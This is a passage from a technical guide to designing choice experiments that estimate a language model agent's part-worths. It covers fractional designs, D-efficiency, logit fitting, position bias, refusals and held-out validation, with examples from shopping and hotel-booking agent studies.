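This means that two-way interactions can't distort main effects estimated from mirror-image pairs, whatever the resolution of the fraction the pairs came from, but also that the experimenter will never notice the interactions. The agent with the 0.5PR term answers all eight possible mirror-image pairs exactly like an additive agent with coefficients 0.4, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.6. If the experimenter fits the part-worths to four of these pairs and tests the predictions on the other four, they will pass. But they will be wrong for a choice between a fast, irreversible way and a slow, reversible one at the same cost. The additive rule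 predicts that the agent picks the fast one 40% of the time in every such choice, but the true figure is 20% when the user has approved both ways and 65% when the user has approved neither.

### Pairs that reveal interactions

The product of two attributes differs between two options only if exactly one of the attributes differs, so to learn about an interaction, the experimenter has to keep one attribute fixed and change the other. Street, Bunch and Moore found that the best pairs of options for estimating main effects and two-way interactions together differ in about half of the attributes.

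With four attributes, Street and Burgess estimate all ten coefficients from 24 pairs. They pair each of the 16 profiles with a version of itself in which a fixed set of attributes is changed. Changing speed and approval gives eight pairs, which inform every interaction except speed × approval and cost × reversibility. Changing speed and cost gives another eight, which cover those two. Neither set changes reversibility, so its main effect comes from eight more pairs that differ in approval and reversibility. The smallest sets they list for more attributes have 48 pairs for five, 64 for six, 96 for seven and 224 for eight. At 20 answers per pair, the set for eight attributes needs 4,480 answers, which is a heavy load for a panel of people but not for a language model.

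### D-efficiency

Designers compare such sets by their *D-efficiency*, a single number that summarises how precisely a design estimates all the coefficients together. The calculation starts from the information matrix C. Its diagonal records how much the answers reveal about each coefficient, and its other entries record how far the estimates are entangled with one another. The determinant of C grows as the region of plausible values for the coefficients shrinks. For a model with p coefficients,

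D-efficiency = (det C / det C_best)^(1/p)

where C_best belongs to the best possible design for those coefficients. Street and Burgess calculate information per question, so a D-efficiency of 90% means that the experimenter needs about 11% more answers to get the same precision overall. The number of distinct pairs is a separate matter. An experimenter can spend 480 answers on 24 pairs with 20 answers each or on 80 pairs with six each.

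If the options in every question are equally likely to be chosen, each question provides the same amount of information about every coefficient whose column differs between the options, and none about the others. The efficiency of a balanced design can then be calculated by counting the questions in which each column differs.

| How the pairs are formed, with four attributes | Distinct pairs | Questions that bear on a given main effect | Questions that bear on a given two-way interaction | D-efficiency for all ten coefficients |
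|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror images within the half fraction | 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Any three attributes differ | 32 | 75% | 50% | 98% |
| Any two attributes differ | 48 | 50% | 67% | 99% |
| Any two or three attributes differ | 80 | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The four mirror-image pairs have a D-efficiency of 100% for the four main effects but 0% for all ten coefficients together. A reported efficiency is therefore meaningless without a list of the effects it covers. Estimating the interactions also makes the main-effect estimates somewhat less precise. In the last design, only 60% of the questions provide information about any one main effect, so the experimenter needs two-thirds more answers to estimate the main effects as precisely as with mirror-image pairs.

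A design can contain well-chosen profiles and still pair them poorly. One common method takes a fractional design for twice as many attributes as needed and uses half of the columns for one option and half for the other. Street and Burgess tried this with four attributes. In one version, four of the 16 pairs offered the same profile twice, and the D-efficiency for main effects was about 60%. Removing those pairs raised it to about 67%. Another version reached only 50%.

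### Prior guesses and utility balance

These efficiencies assume that all coefficients are zero, so every option is equally likely to be chosen. But designers run the experiment because they expect some attributes to affect the choice. In the logit model, the information in an answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing one of the options. This is largest when P is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the choice becomes more predictable.

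This greatly reduces the information from the agent's mirror-image pairs. Profile 1 is better than profile 8 on every attribute, and the agent picks it 99% of the time, so its choice between them provides about 4% as much information as a choice between two equally likely options. With the agent's actual coefficients, the four pairs together provide only 34% of the information calculated by assuming zero coefficients.

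In *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, Huber and Zwerina (1996) proposed using reasonable guesses about the coefficients to build sets of options with more similar choice probabilities, a property they called *utility balance*. In five designs, this method reduced the number of respondents needed for a given level of error by 10–50%. The gains were smaller but still substantial when the guesses were badly wrong.

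In the agent's case, changing one pair shows the effect. Suppose the experimenter replaces the pair of profiles 1 and 8 with a choice between a fast, unapproved, cheap, reversible option and a slow, approved, expensive, irreversible one. These are also mirror images, but approval now counts against the other three attributes, so the utilities differ by only 0.6. The information rises from 34% to 53% of the promised amount, so the experimenter needs about 36% fewer answers for the same overall precision, but the estimates are no longer independent of one another. Huber and Zwerina treat this as a trade-off between utility balance and three older aims: keeping the estimates uncorrelated, showing each level equally often, and repeating levels within a set as little as possible.

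For language models, the guesses can come from a pilot. The experimenter can ask the four mirror-image questions, fit rough coefficients and choose the remaining pairs within an hour. Including one lopsided pair like 1 and 8 is still useful, because a model that often picks the option that is worse on every attribute is probably not responding to the descriptions.

Efficiency calculations also assume that a chooser is equally consistent on every kind of question. Street and Burgess leave open whether choices become more complex when more attributes differ, and whether people then answer less consistently. *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* describes a randomised trial in which patients with schizophrenia answered questions from either a traditional orthogonal design, built to keep the estimates uncorrelated, or a D-efficient one.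 An overall test found no difference between the two sets of coefficients. That result is reassuring about bias but provides little evidence about precision, since two designs can give the same coefficients on average while one needs far more answers to estimate them as precisely. An experimenter can check a language model's consistency directly by asking it some questions in which two attributes differ and others in which four do, then comparing the sizes of the estimated part-worths.

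### Random designs

The simplest alternative to constructing a design is to draw pairs of profiles at random. With four two-level attributes, any profile has 15 possible partners. A given attribute differs in 8 of them, and so does the product of any two attributes. About 53% of random questions therefore bear on each main effect and each two-way interaction. For estimating main effects alone, random pairs are little more than half as good as mirror-image pairs. In the best design for estimating all ten coefficients, 60% of questions bear on each coefficient, so random pairs have an average D-efficiency of 89%.

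Random pairs also give information about three-way interactions at the same rate, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide beforehand which effects to give up. Each effect has one perfect alias in a half fraction, but overlaps a little with many other effects in a random selection. The 89% is an average over many questions, so a small random suite may by chance contain hardly any pairs that separate two particular effects. Random drawing is therefore a sensible default when the experimenter can easily collect many answers and suspects interactions but can't guess which. A constructed design is safer when the experimenter can ask only a few dozen distinct questions.

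### Forbidden combinations

Designers usually leave out combinations that make no sense, such as a free option that costs 100 dollars. An experimenter may also prefer not to present some combinations that are possible. Suppose the agent's experimenter excludes every profile that is both unapproved and irreversible. Twelve of the 16 profiles remain, and approval and reversibility are correlated at −0.5 across them. If pairs are drawn at random, estimating either attribute's coefficient with the same precision takes 50% more answers than it would with all 16 profiles.

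Mirror-image pairs work less well. Excluding pairs of an approved, reversible way with its mirror image, an unapproved, irreversible one, leaves only pairs of an approved, irreversible way with an unapproved, reversible one. In all of these, approval favors one option and reversibility favors the other, so we can estimate the difference between their coefficients from the answers, but not either coefficient by itself.

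The interaction between approval and reversibility can't be estimated separately. In the three remaining combinations, P×R always equals P + R − 1, so the main effects absorb it. An interaction of 0.5 would raise the estimates to 1.5 for approval and 1.1 for reversibility, and the fitted rule would then score the excluded combination 2.0 too low. An interaction of −0.5 would make the score 2.0 too high. If the combination can never occur, nobody needs the prediction, and the exclusion only makes the estimates less precise. If the experimenter left it out because it seemed unrealistic or alarming, the suite can't show how an agent would choose in a situation it may one day face.

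### Why designers expect few interactions

Designers have some evidence that most of the interactions they leave out are negligible. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006), in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, reanalysed 113 data sets from published experiments and counted the active effects, meaning those large enough to stand out from the noise. About 41% of main effects were active, against 11% of two-way interactions, a pattern statisticians call *hierarchy*. Interactions were also much more likely to be active when their attributes had active main effects, which is called *heredity*. About a third were active when both attributes had active main effects, around 5% when one did, and under 1% when neither did. The general scarcity of active effects is called *sparsity*.

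Designers use heredity to interpret aliased estimates. Douglas Montgomery's textbook *Design and Analysis of Experiments* describes an engineer who varied temperature, pressure, formaldehyde concentration and stirring rate to speed up a filtration process. In the half fraction with the same structure as the agent's, the estimated effects were 19.0 for temperature, 14.0 for concentration, 16.5 for stirring and only 1.5 for pressure. One estimate, −18.5, combined the interaction between temperature and concentration with the interaction between pressure and stirring. Because pressure seemed to have no effect, the natural reading was that temperature and concentration interacted, and the full set of 16 runs supported this. On this reading, more formaldehyde raised the filtration rate by 32.5 at the low temperature and lowered it by 4.5 at the high one. The interaction was about as large as the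 largest main effect, even though interactions are expected to be rare in this field.

Even if the 11% rate carried over to language models, it would not make the additive rule safe. Four attributes have six two-way interactions, and if each is active with a probability of 11%, independently of the others, the chance that none is active is about 50%. For six attributes, with 15 interactions, it is 17%. A suite's attributes are also not a random selection, because the designer picks the ones that seem likely to matter. The rate of about a third is then the more relevant one, and with it the chance that four attributes have no active interaction falls to about 9%. (These are rough figures, and an active interaction can still be too small to change many predictions.)

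There are reasons to expect a language model to depart further from this record. The published experiments largely concern engineering, where the attributes are often quantities such as temperature, and moderate changes in them tend to have roughly additive effects. Approval is a different sort of attribute, because its purpose is to change what else is acceptable. A developer may also train or instruct a model to follow conditional rules, such as never to take an irreversible step without approval. If such a rule lowers the utility of unapproved, irreversible ways by K and leaves all others alone, its contribution is

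−K(1 − P)(1 − R)/4 = −K/4 + (K/4)P + (K/4)R − (K/4)PR

A rule that applies only when two conditions both hold creates two main effects and an interaction, all of equal size. A rule that requires three conditions creates seven effects of equal size, four of which are interactions, so hierarchy does not hold at all for these effects.

A designer who knows or suspects such a rule can choose a fraction that aliases the rule's interaction with one that is unlikely to matter. In the half fraction with R = T×P×C, P×R shares its column with T×C, and there is no obvious reason for cost to affect a file-moving agent's choices more when the transfer is fast. A large estimate for that column would therefore suggest an interaction between approval and reversibility, as long as some pairs differ in only one of those two attributes.

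## Collecting choices and estimating part-worths

After choosing the pairs, the experimenter presents them to the model as text. The model's answer can be affected by features of the text that are not part of the design, such as which option comes first, the order of the attributes in each description and the wording of the question. A good protocol varies these features independently of the attributes, so that they don't bias the part-worths.

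### Asking the questions

Each question should go into a new conversation that contains none of the earlier questions or answers. If the conversation includes the model's earlier choices, its later choices may be more consistent with them, and 100 answers would then provide less information than 100 independent ones.

Each pair should also appear in both orders. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 language models to book hotel rooms in New York, using descriptions of 179 real hotels with ten attributes each. Every task appeared a second time with the options swapped. Five small models with publicly available weights took the first option 88% to 100% of the time, whatever the hotels were. Their answers contain almost no information about hotels, so Kireyev excluded them before estimating preferences. The other 23 models responded to the attributes, but some still leaned towards one position.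 Mistral-Nemo 12B took the first option 81% of the time, while the Qwen3 models among them did so only about 20% of the time.

Other studies find weaker position effects. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models spread their choices almost evenly over the positions when the order was random, and people showed more position bias than the models. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that position affected shopping agents at the moment of choice mainly when reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before answering) was set lower. There is no general estimate of the effect, so the experimenter has to measure it for the model being studied, at the settings that will be used in practice.

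The order of the attributes within a description needs the same treatment. Kireyev tried four changes of format on six models: moving the price to the top, presenting the hotels as data records, adding a client with mild preferences, and asking for reasoning before the answer. The ranking of the models by how much they would pay for better reviews stayed similar, but the amounts changed considerably. Adding the client raised the value that Gemma2 9B placed on one extra review point (out of ten) from $70 to $215, and asking for reasoning lowered Phi-4 Mini's from $1,020 to $147. A suite that collects only single-letter answers may therefore poorly predict the choices of an agent that reasons before it acts, even if its part-worths have the right signs.

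### Repeated answers and varied wordings

Asking the same question 20 times shows how often the model gives each answer to that exact prompt. It doesn't show what would have happened with a different prompt. Suppose that a coefficient varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that N answers have a sampling variance of 1/N, as they do in the simple case worked out below. With m wordings, the standard error is

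√(0.2²/m + 1/N)

| Wordings | Answers in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.07 |

A hundred answers spread over ten wordings give a better estimate than 10,000 answers to one wording. The 0.2 is invented, but an experimenter can estimate the real figure by fitting the answers to each wording separately.

Repeating a question adds no information if the AI model always gives the same answer. The *temperature* setting controls how much chance enters the model's output, and at zero the model gives its highest-scoring answer every time. Kireyev ran the main experiment at temperature zero and varied the questions, drawing a new price, room type and other details each time a pair of hotels appeared. In a statistical model fitted to such data, the random term represents the variation in choices that the attributes don't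 explain. A prediction of 70% then means that the AI model will choose the better option in about 70% of similar pairs, not in 70% of repetitions of one pair.

### Answer-token probabilities

Some models allow the experimenter to skip sampling. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a score called a *logit*. If u(A) and u(B) are the logits of the answers "A" and "B" and τ is the temperature, then

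ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = (u(A) − u(B)) / τ

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that sampling an answer from a model's logits is exactly McFadden's random utility model, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the size of the random term. For models with public weights, they read the gap between the two answers' logits directly and regressed it on the differences between the options. The gap has no sampling error, whereas estimating the same log-odds from twenty sampled answers to an evenly matched question would give a standard error of about 0.45.

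The formula also shows why a report of part-worths should state the temperature. Halving the temperature doubles every part-worth, and at temperatures close to zero, an experimenter can recover only the ranking of the options from the answers. The experimenter can use the formula to convert part-worths between temperatures, but only when the whole answer is one token. If the model writes out its reasoning first, much of the randomness comes from the reasoning, and the probability of the final "A" applies only to the particular reasoning that came before it. The experimenter then has to sample complete responses. This is usually necessary with commercial models too, because their developers don't typically reveal the logits.

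### Refusals and unreadable answers

The rule for handling invalid answers should be set before the experiment starts. Part of the rule deals with formatting. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between 10,000 pairs of invented applicants for immigration to the United States. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote "Case 1" and sometimes "Case 1." with a full stop, but every answer was valid once they ignored the punctuation.

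Refusals are harder to deal with. A common rule is to fit only the valid answers. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), an experiment on how models choose between software tools from their descriptions, counts only the trials in which the model called one of the tools on offer. This rule can leave the part-worths intact but give a misleading picture of how the model behaves. For example, the file-moving agent chooses between option A, with a utility of 0.9, and option B, with 0.3. If refusing has a utility of 1.5, the logit model predicts that the agent will refuse 54% of the time, pick A 30% of the time and pick B 16% of the time. A's share of the valid answers is still 65%, the same as if the agent could not refuse, but someone who reads that as a forecast will expect A more than twice as often as the agent picks it.

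If an agent can decline in practice, the experimenter should include "neither" as an option in the suite and estimate its utility. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, did so when they had five language models choose between energy policies and between messaging apps. The experimenter should also report refusals separately for each profile. If the agent refuses whenever an option is both unapproved and irreversible, dropping its refusals removes that combination from the data, which has the same consequences as forbidding it in the design.

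### The conditional logit

For a menu of m options, the conditional logit gives option i the probability

P(i) = exp(U(i)) / ( exp(U(1)) + exp(U(2)) + … + exp(U(m)) )

With two options this reduces to the formula used so far. To fit it, the experimenter writes each utility as a sum of unknown part-worths and looks for the values that make the observed answers most probable. The *log-likelihood* is

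LL = ln P(choice 1) + ln P(choice 2) + … + ln P(choice N)

where each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the option actually chosen. If the agent picked A in 13 of 20 answers to one question, these contribute 13 ln P + 7 ln(1 − P), which is largest at P = 0.65. The part-worths have to serve all the questions at once, so the fitted probability for any one question will usually differ a little from the observed share. The log-likelihood has no separate local peaks, which means that standard software finds the best values reliably when finite ones exist. For pairs, the whole procedure is a logistic regression of "chose A" on the differences between A and B.

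The size of a coefficient depends on how the levels are coded. If approved is coded as +1 and not approved as −1, the agent's coefficient for approval is 1.0. If they are coded as 1 and 0, it is 2.0, because it then measures the full difference between the two levels. Mao and Zhao used the second method, with the last level of each attribute as the zero. Both codings give the same predictions.

Coefficients need more careful interpretation when the model includes interactions. For the agent with the extra 0.5PR term, the reversibility coefficient under +1/−1 coding is 0.6, so the average step from irreversible to reversible is 1.2. Under 0/1 coding, the coefficient is only 0.2, because it measures the step when approval is coded 0. Both codings describe the same agent, but an analyst who mistook the 0.2 for a main effect would conclude that reversibility hardly matters.

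For a numerical attribute, the experimenter can estimate a separate part-worth for each level or fit a curve. Kireyev tried both for price. A straight line, which assumes a $50 discount has the same effect at any price, fitted better for ten models, and a logarithm, which assumes a 10% discount has the same effect at any price, fitted better for another ten.

### A term for position

Position enters the formula as another amount added to the utility. With two options,

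ln( P(first) / P(second) ) = c + U(first) − U(second)

where c is the advantage of being listed first. For longer menus, each position has its own term, and one position serves as zero.

The analysis needs this term even when every pair is shown in both orders. Suppose c is 1 and A leads B by 0.6. When A comes first, its log-odds are 1.6 and the agent picks it 83% of the time. When A comes second, its log-odds are −0.4 and the agent picks it 40% of the time. The two log-odds average 0.6, which is the correct lead, but the two percentages average 62%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.48. An analyst who pools the two orders without a position term will therefore estimate part-worths that are too small. If c were 3, the pooled lead would be 0.11. Fitting c prevents this as long as the advantage of coming first is the same for every pair.

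The experimenter can test for a position effect by offering the same option twice. Buchanan and Foster did this when testing how consistently models chose between investments. Most of the models' choices respected the ranking of the options, but equal treatment of identical options was among the weakest results. Buchanan and Foster note that this instability is visible in the choices only when the options are close. This follows from the logit formula, in which a c of 1 raises the probability of choosing the first option from 50% to 73% when the pair is evenly matched, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% when the first option already leads by 4. If the option listed first is always labelled "A", c also includes any preference for that letter.

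### What the choices can identify

The answers identify only differences in utility, measured against the spread of the random term. This makes it easy to misread a comparison between two models. The coefficient on the logarithm of price in Kireyev's data was −7.02 for GPT-5.4 and −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B, nearly 18 times smaller. Part of that gap reflects how consistently each model chooses, not how much price matters to it compared with quality. Dividing one coefficient by another removes the common scale. At a price of $250 a night, the value of one extra review point is

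(review coefficient / size of the log-price coefficient) × $250

This ratio was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano. Across 20 models it ranged from $68 to $1,071 and was almost uncorrelated with how consistently the models chose, so ratios are the right figures for comparing priorities. But to predict how often a model will pick an option, the experimenter needs the coefficients themselves, because the frequency depends on the noise in its choices.

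### How many answers are enough

The precision of a coefficient depends on how much information each answer adds. With +1/−1 coding, the two options in a pair that differs on an attribute are 2 apart on it, and the information in one answer about that coefficient is

2² × P(1 − P)

When the options are evenly matched, P is 0.5 and each pair provides 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit of information. In an orthogonal design, where the estimates don't interfere with each other, the information adds up across pairs. A hundred independent pairs therefore provide 100 units, and the standard error is 1/√100 = 0.1.

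With a standard error of 0.1, the agent's speed coefficient of 0.4 has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.6. This interval implies that if two options differ only in speed, the agent would choose the fast one between 60% and 77% of the time. Halving the interval takes four times as many answers. Showing that speed matters more than cost takes even more answers, because their coefficients differ by only 0.1. The experimenter needs about 800 answers to make that gap two standard errors wide.

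The figure of 0.1 is the best case, because it assumes evenly matched options.

| Share of the more frequent choice | Information per answer | Standard error from 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 1.6 |

The calculation also assumes that answers are independent. If 100 answers come from asking about each of five pairs 20 times, anything peculiar to one pair, such as an odd phrase, affects all 20 of its answers in the same direction. A *cluster bootstrap* accounts for this. The analyst draws pairs at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each drawn pair, refits the model, and repeats this many times to see how much the coefficients vary. Kireyev did this 500 times with 450 pairs of hotels, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

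### When the model almost never varies

Suppose the agent faces 100 pairs that differ only in approval and picks the approved option every time, a pattern statisticians call *separation*. The log-likelihood is −100 ln(1 + exp(−2p)), where p is the approval coefficient. It is −12.7 at p = 1, −1.8 at p = 2 and −0.25 at p = 3. It keeps rising towards zero as p increases, so no finite p maximises it.

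The problem can also involve several attributes at once. If any set of part-worths gives the chosen option the higher utility in every question, doubling all of them makes every observed choice more probable, and doubling them again improves the fit further. The standard method therefore cannot estimate the part-worths of an additive agent that never makes a mistake. Software that doesn't detect the problem stops at some arbitrary point and reports very large coefficients with even larger standard errors.

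Such answers do provide inequalities, as the fixed rankings did in the discussion of the additive rule. Consider the four mirror-image pairs from the half fraction, and an agent that always picks the option with the higher utility. It chooses profile 1 over 8, 2 over 7, 6 over 3 and 5 over 4, so

- t + p + c + r > 0
- t + p > c + r
- p + r > t + c
- p + c > t + r

Adding the last three conditions in pairs shows that p is larger than each of the other coefficients. But all four conditions also hold if p is 1 and the rest are zero, because the approved option won every time. An agent that cares only about approval would have given the same four answers. This suite therefore can't predict the choice between two approved options, although the same four pairs were enough to find all four coefficients of the noisy agent.

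This difficulty can occur even with large data sets. Mao and Zhao found that GPT-4 "almost categorically" rejected applicants who had once entered the country without authorisation. That leaves few exceptions from which to estimate how large an advantage on the other attributes would outweigh the unauthorised entry.

Asking better questions helps most. Once it's clear that approval always decides the choice, the experimenter can keep approval the same in both options, so the agent has to trade speed against cost or reversibility. If cost is a number, the experimenter can also search for the point where the choice changes. If the agent pays $10 extra for a fast transfer but not $1,000, ten questions that each test the middle of the remaining range will locate the switching point to within $1. The amount of noise is still unknown, but if the agent's choices hardly ever vary, the switching point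 is enough to predict them.

Token probabilities also solve the problem where they are available. A model that picks the approved option 9,999 times in 10,000 has a finite gap of 9.2 between its logits, and the experimenter can read it from one answer. If the experimenter can't access the logits, raising the temperature can help when the answer is a single token. For example, with a gap of 6 and a temperature of 1, the model picks the better option 99.75% of the time, and 100 answers estimate the gap with a standard error of about 2.0. At a temperature of 2, the share falls to 95%, and the standard error is about 0.9 after converting back to the original scale. Higher temperatures also produce more invalid answers, which limits the gain.

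The remaining remedy is to add information from outside the data. A *penalty* subtracts an amount from the log-likelihood that grows with the size of the coefficients, so extreme values no longer pay. A *prior* does the same thing in the language of probability, by stating in advance which values are plausible. For the 100 unanimous answers, a normal prior centred on zero gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated approval coefficient | Predicted choices for an approved option over one that differs only in approval | The same, if the unapproved option has other advantages worth 4 |
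|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 98.9% | 62% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 99.6% | 84% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 99.9% | 96% |

The choice of prior makes almost no difference to predictions for questions like those already asked, but it determines the prediction for a harder trade-off. On their own, the 100 answers show only, with 95% confidence, that the agent picks the unapproved option less than 3% of the time, which puts the coefficient above about 1.75. A penalised estimate should therefore be reported with results from several penalties.

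Experimenters can also estimate the prior from data. Feng and colleagues prompted each model to answer as one of several hundred participants in an earlier human study, and fitted a *hierarchical Bayes* logit. This method estimates separate part-worths for each simulated respondent but assumes they come from a common distribution, so the estimates for a respondent with too few or too uniform answers are pulled towards those of the other respondents. An experimenter with a single model could treat each wording of the prompt as a respondent.

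### A shopping agent's part-worths

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues fitted a conditional logit to the purchases of AI shopping agents in ACES, a simulated online shop they built, where an agent sees a set of products and buys one. In each trial, they shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags such as "sponsored". In a real shop, more expensive products may also be better, which can make price look less important to buyers than it is. Setting prices at random removes this link between price and quality.

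The agents chose from eight products in two rows of four. The estimates below come from almost 4,000 choices by each of three models from 2025.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Overall pick" tag | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
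| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| First column instead of fourth | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Second column instead of fourth | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |

Price enters the utility function as a logarithm, so a 10% price cut adds −1.623 × ln 0.9 = 0.171 to a product's utility for Claude Sonnet 4. This multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(0.171) = 1.19, a 19% increase. The increase is also 19% for GPT-4.1, and it is 26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If Claude Sonnet 4 bought a product 10% of the time, the cut would raise that to 11.6%, because the 19% increase applies to the odds rather than the probability. Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient has a standard error of 0.079, so the 95% interval for the increase in the odds runs from about 17% to 21%.

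The sponsored tag lowers a product's odds of being chosen by 13% for Claude Sonnet 4, 22% for GPT-4.1 and 23% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4, an 8% price cut would make up for it. Position matters far more, and the seller would have to cut the price by 53% to make up for being in the bottom row. The best column also differs between models. GPT-4.1 favoured the first, and Claude Sonnet 4 the second and third. These effects persisted when the shop was a plain text list, and telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce them. If the researchers hadn't shuffled the products, the effect of a good position could have been mistaken for a preference for the product itself.

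A later poster by Besbes and colleagues names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and uses the same utility formula. The main effects have the same direction as before. Models prefer cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews. A sponsored tag makes them less likely to choose a product, a platform endorsement makes them more likely to, and position effects vary between models. The poster gives no coefficients, so the size of the 10% price effect in these models is still unknown. The study also found that updating a model can drastically change which products it buys, so the coefficients in the table may not apply to a newer model.

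The formula gives each product its own constant, which absorbs the brand, the title and everything else that the researchers didn't vary. The coefficients can therefore predict the effect of changing a known product's price or position, but they aren't enough to predict choices of a ninth product, which has no constant, just as the canoe had no row in the table of 500 outcomes. The file-moving agent's options consist entirely of the four attributes, so they don't need such constants.

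### Predicting a choice with its uncertainty

The experimenter scores an untested profile by summing its part-worths, as in the first example with the file-moving agent. The experimenter should also carry the uncertainty in the part-worths through this calculation.

Take options A (slow, approved, dear, reversible) and B (fast, not approved, cheap, reversible) again. Their difference is −2t + 2p − 2c = 0.6, which gives 65%. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, then the standard error of the difference is

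√( (2 × 0.1)² + (2 × 0.1)² + (2 × 0.1)² ) = 0.35

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 1.28, and the interval for the probability of choosing A runs from 48% to 78%. The suite's answers aren't quite enough to establish that A is the more likely choice, even though each coefficient looked fairly precise. With four times as many answers, the interval for the probability would shrink to 56% to 72%. Uncertainty grows with the number of attributes on which the options differ, so predictions tend to be least certain for the most unusual combinations.

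When the errors are not independent, the calculation needs their covariances:

SE² = sum over all j and k of d(j) × d(k) × Cov(w(j), w(k))

where d(j) is the difference between the options' codes on attribute j. This can matter a great deal. Suppose that approval and reversibility nearly always traded off against each other in the suite, so that each coefficient has a standard error of 0.3 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the coefficients then has a standard error of 0.13, and their sum one of 0.58. Choices that set approval against reversibility are predictable, but choices between an option with both and an option with neither are much less so.

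Simulation is often simpler. The experimenter draws 1,000 sets of part-worths from their estimated distribution, calculates the probability for each set, and reports the average and the range of the middle 95%. Averaging corrects for the overconfidence that tends to result from treating the estimates as exact. If the estimated lead is 4 with a standard error of 2, the formula gives 98% for a lead of exactly 4, but the average over the plausible leads is about 92%.

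The prediction also depends on the order in which the options are listed. If c is 1 and A will be listed second, the 65% falls to 40%. If the order is unknown, the experimenter should average the predictions for both orders. Predicting how many of the next 20 choices will go to A requires adding chance variation to the uncertainty in the 65%. Even if the 65% were exactly right, the count would typically differ from its expected value of 13 by about two. None of these intervals allows for the possibility that the additive rule is wrong.

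### Why average effects on probability are not enough

Many choice experiments report a different quantity, the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). This is the change in the probability of choosing an option when one attribute moves from one level to another, averaged over the levels of everything else in both options. It's easy to understand, and if the attributes are randomised, it can be estimated without assuming that utility is additive. Mao and Zhao present their results in a similar form. GPT-4's probability of admitting an applicant was about 0.156 higher if the applicant was fleeing persecution than if they were joining family.

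For the file-moving agent, with all 16 profiles equally common, the AMCEs are 34 percentage points for approval, 19 for reversibility, 13 for speed and 10 for cost. They rank the attributes correctly, but adding them together doesn't reliably predict choices. When one option is better than the other on every attribute, adding all four effects to an even 50% gives the better option a 125% chance of being chosen, while the part-worths give it 99%.

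The sum fails because the same part-worth changes an option's share much more when the choice is close than when it is lopsided. Gaining approval raises an option's share from 50% to 88% when two unapproved options are otherwise equal, but only from 0.7% to 4.7% when the option trails by 5. The AMCE of 34 points is an average over many such cases, so it depends on the rest of the suite. Adding a fifth attribute with a coefficient of 3 would lower approval's AMCE from 34 points to 18, but would not change its part-worth or the agent's choice between any two options with the same level of the fifth attribute.

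## Accuracy on choices that were held out

Part-worths nearly always give a fairly good match to the choices used to fit them, so a good fit is weak evidence about any other choice. A fair test uses choices left out of the fitting, and the strength of its evidence depends on how those choices differ from the ones used to fit the part-worths.

### Three ways for a choice to be new

The analyst can ask the model an old question again. If the file-moving agent picked option A in 13 of its first 20 answers, the analyst predicts that it will pick A in about 13 of the next 20. This tests only whether the choice frequencies are stable, because the old frequencies are enough to make the prediction without any part-worths.

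A *held-out pair* is a pair of profiles that the analyst did not use for fitting, although both profiles may have appeared in other pairs. Part-worths can predict the choices in such pairs accurately, but so can a table that gives every option its own utility, such as the one for the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*.

A *held-out profile* is a combination of levels that appears nowhere in the fitting data, so a table with a separate utility for each profile has no entry for it. Only choices that involve held-out profiles test whether part-worths can predict choices on new combinations.

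A rule can correctly predict every held-out choice between tested profiles and still make errors on untested ones. In the earlier example, an analyst tested half of the 16 profiles and mistook the agent's interaction between approval and reversibility for one between speed and cost. The eight tested profiles form 28 pairs. If the analyst fits the mistaken rule to 20 of them, it will predict the other eight pairs correctly, because the two interactions have the same value in every tested profile. Among the 28 pairs formed by the eight untested profiles, the rule predicts the wrong favourite in four, and its log-odds are off by 2 in 16, enough to turn a true 50% into a predicted 88%.

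To hold out profiles, the analyst has to choose them first and set aside every pair that contains one. The 16 profiles form 120 pairs, and holding out four profiles sets aside 54 of them. The test then involves combinations that the fitting data lacked. If the analyst instead set aside 54 pairs at random, every profile would almost certainly still appear among the other 66, because each profile appears in 15 pairs.

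### Scoring the predictions

*Agreement* is the share of choices in which the model picked the predicted option, regardless of how confident the prediction was. Log loss and the Brier score take confidence into account. *Log loss* is the average negative log-likelihood per new choice. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better for both. The table compares three predictors that are each correct 80% of the time with one that always assigns 50%.

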